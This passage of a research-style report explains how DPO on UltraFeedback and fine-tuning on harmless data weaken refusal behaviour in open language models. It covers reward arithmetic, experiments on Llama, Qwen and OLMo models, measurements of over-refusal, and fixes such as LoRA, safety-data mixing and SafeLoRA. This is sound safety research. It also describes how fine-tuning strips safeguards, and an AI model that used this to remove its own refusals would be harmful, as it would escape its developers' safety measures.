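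### Prompts, answers and ratings

Human preference data is expensive, and in 2023 open-source developers had little of it. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with GPT-4. Its 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets. ShareGPT (conversations people had with ChatGPT) and FLAN (a collection of language tasks) supplied about 20,000 each, and Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supplied about 10,000 each. The rest came from TruthfulQA and from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

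For every prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak early models such as Alpaca-7B and included Meta's cautious Llama 2 chat models. To make the answers vary more, they also gave each model a short instruction, such as to be truthful or to state its confidence. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on every axis, with a reason for each rating.

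DPO needs pairs, so the Zephyr team kept the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and one of the other three as the rejected answer. The pair doesn't record why the chosen answer was rated higher. It may have been more honest, or it may only have followed the instructions more closely.

A refusal of a harmful request would probably get low ratings from GPT-4 for instruction-following and helpfulness. The instruction-following scale runs from 1, for an answer with no alignment to the request, to 5, for one that meets every requirement. The refusal could still get high ratings for honesty and truthfulness because it contains nothing false. As an invented example, suppose a refusal gets 1 for instruction-following and helpfulness and 5 for honesty and truthfulness, while a full answer gets 5 for the first two and 4 for the others. The refusal averages 3 and the full answer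 4.5, so the full answer becomes the chosen response.

GPT-4 had its own safety training, however, and may have marked dangerous answers down even though none of the rating axes covered safety. Caution did not always lower ratings. Cui and colleagues report that the Llama 2 chat models got relatively high honesty ratings, which they attribute to those models' alignment training.

Cui and colleagues wrote that they "did not add safety-oriented conversations intentionally" and warned that models trained on the data could still behave unethically under adversarial prompting.

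### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that most open developers now use on such pairs. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the negative of the quantity given earlier for Zephyr, averaged over all pairs:

loss = − average of log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

r(answer) = β × log[ p(answer | prompt) ÷ p₀(answer | prompt) ]

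The symbols mean what they did there, so p₀ comes from the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began, and a smaller β lets the model drift further from it. The new term, r(answer), is the implicit reward, which is positive if the answer has become more likely since DPO began and negative if less likely. The logistic function is σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the other way:

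gradient = −β × average of { σ( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) × [ ∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected) ] }

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one at each step. The σ term in front weights each pair. At the first step, the model equals its reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer's is higher by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

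The DPO loss has no term for refusals or harm. If a pair has a bomb recipe as the chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected one, DPO trains the model to favor the recipe, just as it would train it to favor a better summary over a worse one.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and found that the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose at first and then declined continuously. When both answers in a pair lose probability, other text must gain it, and the dataset does not determine which text.

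### When the data contain harmful prompts

If the preference data contain harmful prompts and the chosen answers comply, DPO directly trains the model to comply. If the data contain no harmful prompts, refusals can change only through generalization, because the model uses the same parameters to answer harmless and harmful requests, so training on one kind affects the other.

For the direct case, Rafailov and colleagues' mathematics shows how far the model could move. The best possible model under the DPO objective gives each answer this probability:

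p(answer | prompt) = p₀(answer | prompt) × exp( reward ÷ β ) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two possible answers, comply and refuse, Z cancels out:

new odds of complying = old odds × exp( reward gap ÷ β )

In an example with invented numbers, a model complies with 10% of harmful requests before training, so its odds of complying are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The labels imply a reward 0.3 higher for complying than for refusing, and β is 0.1, the value used for Zephyr. Training multiplies the odds by the exponential of 0.3 ÷ 0.1, about 20.1, which raises them to 2.23 and compliance to about 69%.

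A reward gap of 0.3 corresponds to only a slight preference in the labels. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is σ of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.3 means a rater would prefer the compliant answer 57% of the time. That slight preference would be enough to turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually complies. The table shows other gaps with the same starting point and β.

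| Rater prefers the compliant answer | Reward gap | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 43% of the time | −0.3 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 23% |
| 57% | 0.3 | 69% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 94% |

Real training runs stop well before this optimum because they make only a few passes over the data at a low learning rate. The table is best read as showing the direction of change and how sensitive the optimum is. The same arithmetic can also favor safety. In the first row, where the rater leans toward refusal by the same small margin, compliance nearly disappears.

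This probably applies to only a small part of UltraFeedback. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used models to label every pair in five public DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback. The models labeled 95% to 98% of the samples in these datasets as safe. At those rates, UltraFeedback would have between 1,300 and 3,200 unsafe samples. Of its prompts, 49% are requests for information, 13% concern coding and 10% concern reasoning.

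### Do the labels favor helpfulness over safety?

*Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026) tested UltraFeedback's labels directly by scoring both answers in 500 random pairs with three reward models. Two of the models score general quality, and the third, trained on the BeaverTails safety dataset, scores safety.

| Scorer | Agrees with UltraFeedback's label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (general quality) | 73.0% |
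| ArmoRM-8B (general quality) | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's BeaverTails safety score | 45.2% |

The general scorers agreed with about three labels in four. That matches the result from Djuhera and colleagues, whose own reward model agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three other datasets. The safety scorer disagreed with the label in 274 of the 500 pairs (54.8%), compared with about 250 expected if the labels were unrelated to safety. The study reports a 3.3% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. It concludes that the result is consistent with labels that encode one particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety.

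That conclusion is reasonable, but the 54.8% does not mean that helpfulness and safety conflict in more than half of the dataset. If Djuhera and colleagues' labels are right, only about 10 to 25 of the 500 pairs were unsafe, so nearly all the disagreements concern harmless pairs, such as two explanations of photosynthesis. The safety scorer still has to rank one answer higher, perhaps because it is shorter or more hedged.

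The result suggests that the labels slightly disfavor cautious answers overall. It doesn't show whether they favor refusals on harmful requests, which is where refusals matter. A more direct test would select the unsafe prompts, find the pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, and count how often the refusal is chosen.

### Refusals before and after training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the largest measured loss in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started from OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, early in its pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, then ran supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, which included refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

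After the supervised stage, the model refused 89.5% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests. DPO cut that by 32.2 points, to about 57%. The loss varied a great deal by test:

- 11.7 points on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests;
- 33.0 points on BeaverTails;
- 51.9 points on the unsafe half of XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar.

The same recipe gave a similar result on a second model, Pythia-1B, where refusals fell from 84.3% to 59.0%.

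Since UltraFeedback probably contains some harmful prompts, these runs can't separate the effect of direct training from that of generalization. Lu and colleagues came much closer in another experiment, where they took the same OLMo model after its supervised stage and trained it by reinforcement learning on a single task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its accuracy on the task rose from near zero to 59%, and its refusals fell by 16.9 points. A second arithmetic task reduced refusals by 18.2 points. Neither task contains a harmful request or a refusal, so generalization alone can reduce refusals. The next section covers the same effect in supervised training on harmless data.

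A model can refuse less often without giving more dangerous answers. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its opening contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A trained classifier gave the same label for 97% to 99% of replies, so the fall in refusals is real. But the model scored only about 26% on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing would score 25%, so its attempts at harmful instructions were probably not much use to anyone.

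The main contrary result comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They also repeated some runs with PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their safety score averages results on XSTest, including its harmless prompts, and ToxiGen, whose prompts are meant to elicit hateful text about groups of people.

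| Preference data | Method | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 after supervised training) | – | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 91.9 |
| UltraFeedback | PPO | 91.8 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | DPO | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer | DPO | 92.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | DPO | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | PPO | 79.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | DPO | 58.1 |

Training on UltraFeedback left safety unchanged and produced the best overall average of the 14 datasets. HelpSteer, which also lacks a harmlessness axis, did not reduce safety either. Training on Chatbot Arena votes, however, removed much of the safety gained from supervised training (the Llama 2 base model scored 32.7). Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters tend to prefer more toxic answers.

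Cui and colleagues, who created UltraFeedback, used PPO to train UltraLM-13B with a reward model built from UltraFeedback and three other datasets, including the helpful half of Anthropic's data. They reported that GPT-4 scored the trained model above GPT-3.5-turbo on questions about toxicity and ethics. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments provide, because GPT-4 had also supplied the UltraFeedback ratings and was judging the quality of answers, not counting refusals.

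All these models had been through supervised training before preference tuning. For a model that never learned to refuse much, the best available evidence is the comparison between the two Zephyrs. The version with three passes of DPO gave four times as many unsafe answers as the version with one, but the two also differed in other ways. Some instruct models refuse few harmful requests even before further tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, as released, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

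### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over UltraFeedback probably comes from the starting model. Lu and colleagues deliberately used a model that had barely begun pretraining, whereas Tülu 2 builds on a fully pretrained one. When they repeated their experiment on OLMo-2-1B pretrained on about four trillion tokens, the model still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests after DPO, 70.9% on BeaverTails and 84.7% on the unsafe half of XSTest. The average was 85%, compared with about 57% for the early version. Almost everyone who publishes a fine-tune starts from a fully pretrained model, so the 32-point loss probably overstates UltraFeedback's effect on a typical fine-tune.

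A model's refusal rate before DPO did not predict how far it would fall. Lu and colleagues made another copy of the early model whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them). After supervised training, this copy refused slightly less often than the web-text copy, 88.2% against 89.5%, but its rate fell only 24.0 points in DPO, 8.2 points less than the web-text copy's. This protection largely disappeared when the safety text came earlier and ordinary web text came last, and it shrank to about half a point in the fully pretrained model. A publisher who checks that the parent model refuses reliably still has to test again after training.

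The tests also differ. Lu and colleagues counted only refusals of harmful requests. Ivison and colleagues averaged ToxiGen, which measures toxic language, and XSTest, which rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In their score, a drop in over-refusal could therefore offset a modest loss of refusals of harmful requests, but not a large one. Even with a perfect ToxiGen result, an average of 91.9 requires at least 83.8 on XSTest, which a model that refused fewer than half of the harmful requests could not reach.

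The source of the prompts may matter as much as the rating axes. Ivison and colleagues also trained separately on subsets of UltraFeedback. The ShareGPT prompts lowered the safety score to 87.5, the largest drop among the prompt sources, while the FalseQA prompts left it at 92.2. ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena both contain prompts typed by real users, which presumably include more dubious requests than textbook tasks do. FalseQA gives a model practice in pushing back on a question. This pattern would fit direct training on harmful prompts, but the researchers did not count those prompts, and the subsets also differ in size and style.

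Training settings explain some of the variation. On the 2023 Arena votes, PPO preserved 12 more points of safety than DPO. Lu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced the loss of refusals. A difference in β can't explain why Tülu 2 kept more of its safety behavior. Ivison and colleagues used 0.01, which allows more drift from the starting model than the 0.1 used by Lu and colleagues.

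Publishers who choose settings by benchmark score may end up with higher learning rates. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the highest learning rate tested gave the best overall results on UltraFeedback at every model size. That rate was eight times the one in Lu and colleagues' main runs. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the best runs also used the highest β tested, which should keep the model closer to its reference. It is unclear whether the higher learning rate or the higher β would affect refusals more, but measuring refusals across the same grid of settings would show this.

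### Adding safety pairs

A publisher can avoid relying on generalization by adding harmful prompts to the preference data, with refusals as the chosen answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains such data, and training on it raised Tülu 2's safety score slightly. Tülu 3 kept safety data in the mix and used UltraFeedback as one of several sources.

Training on pairs that prefer a refusal to a compliant answer can reduce a model's refusals of harmless prompts, although the obvious worry is that it will increase them. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested such pairs in Hausa, a West African language. After supervised training and then DPO, the model refused every harmful test prompt and only 11% of harmless ones, a smaller share of harmless prompts than before DPO. The study concludes that the model learned to refuse fluently from supervised training and learned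 when to refuse from DPO. DPO could not replace the supervised stage because it gave the model no incentive to write good Hausa.

The source of the refusals in preference data affects what a model learns from them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose developers built more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction-following and safety. The model assigned very low probability to refusals written by people, and training it to prefer them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. Training on refusals the model had generated itself taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects.

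In *Command A* (2025), Cohere found that preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than supervised training at making a model safer. For the part of the system that specialized in safety, it therefore ran preference tuning on helpfulness pairs and supervised training on safety examples at the same time, with equal weight. A publisher could adapt this method by keeping UltraFeedback for the preference loss and adding a supervised loss on refusals, so that every stage of training continues to reward them.

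Other researchers have tried to manage the conflict through the preference data or the loss. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues) uses reward models to identify samples that improve one objective without harming another. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervised method that balances safety and helpfulness with fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

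A much simpler check is possible for UltraFeedback itself because Djuhera and colleagues published a safety label for every sample. Before training, a publisher could use those labels to pull out the few thousand unsafe samples and see which answer is marked as chosen. Djuhera and colleagues left safety out of their own recipe for selecting data because it did not correlate significantly with performance, but they measured performance on the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks and two coding tests, none of which measured refusals.

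## Fine-tuning on harmless data: the 2023 experiment and its successors

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed this in a 2023 experiment, published at ICLR as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In similar experiments since then, newer models have lost anywhere from no measurable share of their refusals to most of them.

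### The 2023 experiment

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had refused almost every harmful request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public sets of everyday instructions with answers. They also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures. Each run made one pass over the data. The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into each update).

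The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
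| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals but did not remove them, and the model still avoided the worst rating on more than 80% of requests. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but extra passes over the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, which weakened refusals far more.

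### Larger and smaller losses in newer models

Hobbyists often train an adapter instead of all the weights, because this needs much less memory. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues compared four ways of training one in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). LoRA and IA³ insert small trainable parts inside the network, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn a string of artificial tokens placed before the user's text. They applied these methods to versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters, using samples of the two datasets used to train Zephyr. They then tested 235 fine-tunes on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests and used Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses.

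The share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve safety or raise it slightly. The prompt-based methods lowered it more often, and P-Tuning reduced average safety in all 11 categories. Results also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3 barely changed, Qwen improved a little, and only Gemma had a significant average decline. Mistral's results varied most, and it had given safe answers to only 55% of the requests before fine-tuning.

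This is fairly reassuring for a hub, since 96% of the nearly 50,000 adapters whose settings Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face used LoRA. But the average may be too favorable, because the team excluded ten models that failed to run and 19 whose conversation had badly deteriorated. When they trained another 96 models on programming exercises, overall safety fell significantly.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger losses with far less data. They trained two instruct models for five passes over random examples from Alpaca and used the same test, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The table shows harmful compliance rates.

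| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The 100-example runs used batches of 20 and made only 25 updates. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the model from losing its safety behavior. One version of the Llama model complied with none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

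A publisher would probably notice the damage to the models that had all their weights trained. The Llama model's MMLU score dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. The learning rate was 2.5 times the rate Qi and colleagues used for their main Llama runs. These results are best read as a stress test in which refusals weakened before other skills did.

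The Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying. It complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, but its MMLU score fell by only about three points, so someone who checked just the usual benchmarks would have thought the model was fine.

### Does it matter how similar the data are?

The examples used to teach a model to refuse may affect how well its refusals survive later fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by training their own aligned models from Llama 2 base models, because companies rarely publish their alignment data. They used UltraChat to teach conversation and a set of 7,774 harmful prompts and safe answers to teach refusal.

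For each planned fine-tuning task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar a model's internal representations of them were to those of the task data. They trained separate models on equal-sized sets of the most similar, the least similar and randomly selected examples. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

The models with safety data least similar to the fine-tuning data stayed safest in all eight comparisons on these harmless tasks. Their rates of harmful answers were 3 to 10.33 percentage points lower than those of the models with the most similar safety data. The gap was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum, which gave harmful answers to 80.33% of requests with the most similar safety data and 70.00% with the least similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range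 of examples are easier to overwrite with new data of the same kind.

The effect of similarity is probably real but modest. In three of the eight comparisons, random safety data did worse than the most similar data, which does not fit a steady relationship. Chance can also produce gaps of this size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-point difference between two runs of the same recipe. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the seven-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 32.33% of the time if it had learned from all 7,774 safety examples, compared with 39.67% for the best set of 5,000 and 45.33% for the best set of 1,000.

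### Why harmless training disturbs refusals

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses if its answer begins with "I'm sorry" and complies if it begins with "Sure, here is". Ordinary instruction data contain thousands of answers that start helpfully, so training on them could change how a model begins its answer and, as a result, whether it refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) therefore proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the model's behavior at the start of its answers.

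Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer. A staged form of DPO suppressed it about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and the difference persisted 20 to 100 tokens into the reply. This made the models less likely to produce unsafe text when an attacker wrote the start of the answer for them. These results don't show whether the method also preserves refusals through later fine-tuning.

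Another explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal features, the patterns of activity that represent its input. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training separates Llama models' representations of safe and unsafe requests into more distinct clusters. If later training blurs that separation, the model may represent a harmful request as a safe one.

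Forgetting is a simpler possible explanation, since neural networks often lose skills that new training data do not exercise. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and applies methods from continual learning, the study of how to add new skills while keeping old ones. It tests these methods on sentiment classification, mathematics and code.

Finally, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings often cause the damage, and that fine-tuning on harmless data need not make a model much less safe. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, they reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%.

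Several experiments help distinguish these explanations. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by the model they were going to train. The model was far less compliant with harmful requests after fine-tuning on its own answers than after fine-tuning on the original ones. Since the settings were the same, the content or style of the answers must contribute to the loss of safety behavior. This fits both forgetting and a change in how answers begin.

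Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the model retains the underlying knowledge. When they made a damaged Llama model begin its reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", its harmful compliance rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no further training. In another damaged version, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. A fixed phrase can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the models must have retained much of that information.

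They also examined the network's internal activity just before it produced the first word of a reply. After fine-tuning, the signal favoring refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal favoring compliance rose earlier and ended up stronger. When the team copied the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one, 96.9% of the original preference for refusal returned. A high figure is expected here, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of word. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers were producing compliance even though the warning they received was intact.

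To find where refusals had become fragile, Guo and colleagues calculated a quantity called sharpness for each part of the network:

sharpness = the largest value, over all directions v, of the average of (v · g)²

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights, and v is a direction of length 1 in weight space. When sharpness is high, a small weight change in the worst direction greatly alters the chance of a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one component of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, but only about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions in a comparison model.

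An older theory is that fine-tuning weakens safety because a minority of training examples produce updates that oppose it. Removing those examples helps but does not solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues trained the standard Llama model on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, it still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

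These experiments suggest that new data push the model toward helpful openings and that the training settings largely determine how far it moves. Refusals fail early because they depend on a fragile last step. Forgetting probably contributes in long or aggressive runs, where general knowledge also declines. Taraghi and colleagues' finding that learning rate had little consistent effect fits this explanation less well, but they trained only small sets of parameters, and most of the models that failed to run had used high learning rates or particular combinations of method and data.

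### What a single test can miss

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly, running each recipe five times with different random seeds. They tested the resulting models on Xie and colleagues' SORRY-Bench. Every recipe made the models comply with more harmful requests, but the size of the increase was unpredictable. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another.

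Results also varied across repeated tests of the same model, because a model normally picks its words with some randomness. The variation was generally larger after fine-tuning. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one model scolded the user on one attempt and produced xenophobic abuse on another.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on how safety is measured. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests from BeaverTails. For a smaller Llama model, the share of requests it complied with and the share of answers judged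 harmful often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

In some apparent safety failures, the model had only failed to answer in a full sentence. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled many of those letters unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49%.

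The length of fine-tuning also affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes over the data and then improved, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising. A publisher therefore can't assume that longer training is safer, or that shorter training is.

Suppose a publisher tests a fine-tune once on 100 harmful requests and it complies with 16. The small sample alone gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the publisher could not confidently say that the fine-tune is worse than a parent that scored 10%. The publisher would get a better comparison by running both models several times on a few hundred requests, with the same judge and sampling settings, and reading some of the answers. The result would apply only to the tested weights, so a model retrained with the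 same script would need a new test.

### Preventing and repairing the loss

The easiest precaution is to use LoRA or a similar adapter method with a moderate learning rate. After training on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model had a harmful compliance rate of 2.4% with LoRA, compared with 75.4% when they updated every weight. LoRA also preserved more general knowledge. However, its protection weakened with more data, and harmful compliance reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Kim and colleagues propose averaging the model's weights during training as a further safeguard.

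A publisher can also mix harmful requests with refusals into the training data. The benefit varies widely:

- Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca and cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, and no amount they tried restored the original 5.5%.
- Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3% of the mix for the seven-billion-parameter model that had learned from all 7,774 safety examples. On SAMSum, harmful answers fell from 29.67% to 2.67% and the quality of summaries did not suffer. On Alpaca, they fell only from 32.33% to 21.67%, and the chat score slipped from 5.96 to 5.66.

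The learning rate may explain some disappointing results. *AsFT* (2025) found that mixing in safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. It instead restricts the directions in which training can move the weights, which kept harmful answers low over a wider range. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often safety gets worse, because a good average can hide serious failures on particular requests.

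Repairing safety behavior after training can take very few examples. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 after training on 5,000. In most cases this changed general benchmark scores by less than four points, though one reading-comprehension score fell by 10.6. Those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, so a publisher should test for it separately after such a repair. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also starts from the idea that fine-tuning displaces safety behavior without erasing it. Its method adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task.

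SafeLoRA needs no safety examples. It uses the difference between an instruct model's weights and its base model's to estimate the direction of safety training, then corrects the parts of a LoRA fine-tune that depart too far from that direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with either the safest or the most accurate SafeLoRA version.

| Model and task | SafeLoRA version | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA | Unsafe answers, LoRA → SafeLoRA |
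|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Safest | 68.5% → 49.7% | 6.9% → 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Most accurate | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | Most accurate | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | Most accurate | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

On mathematics, a publisher could more than halve the unsafe answers while losing less than one point of accuracy, but the most accurate SafeLoRA versions on science were less accurate and less safe than the ordinary fine-tunes.

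## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: open models that keep safety data

A publisher that includes refusals in the training data from the start has less to fix later, but may worry that refusals will lower its benchmark scores. The best public evidence on this comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and code along with its models. When Ai2 left the safety data out of one supervised training run, the model's safety score fell by 18 points and its other scores barely changed.

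*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Like Hugging Face with Zephyr, Ai2 started from models with no refusal training, but it trained and tested safety as a core skill.

Ai2's current recipe, Olmo 3, starts from its own base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes two kinds of assistant: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. An update, Olmo 3.1, followed in December 2025. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that a successor is on the way. The five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, are base models without assistant training.

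### Three safety datasets

Both recipes draw on the same three sources. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply carry out, some because they are unsafe and others because they are incomplete or impossible to answer. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful and harmless prompts, some direct and some adversarial (worded to get around refusals).

| Training stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Safety share of all prompts |
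|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, preference | 10,983 | 26,356 | 26,356 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 5.9% |

The Tülu 3 preference row describes the pool of prompts Ai2 drew from. The final mixes were smaller, and the published breakdown doesn't show how many safety prompts the mixes kept.

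The harmless prompts are meant to limit over-refusal. If every prompt containing an alarming word were paired with a refusal, a model could learn to refuse any prompt with that word. Pairing a question such as "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" (an invented example) with a real answer trains the model to respond to what the user wants. Lambert and colleagues found that contrastive prompts like this, such as those in CoCoNot, helped to prevent over-refusal. The counts above include both harmful and harmless prompts.

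The method seems to have worked. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and the finished 8-billion-parameter model handled 93.3% correctly. Even if all of the about 30 mistakes were needless refusals, the model would have refused only 12% of the safe prompts.

### The measured cost

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model on the full supervised mix and again without the three safety datasets.

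| Score after supervised training | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
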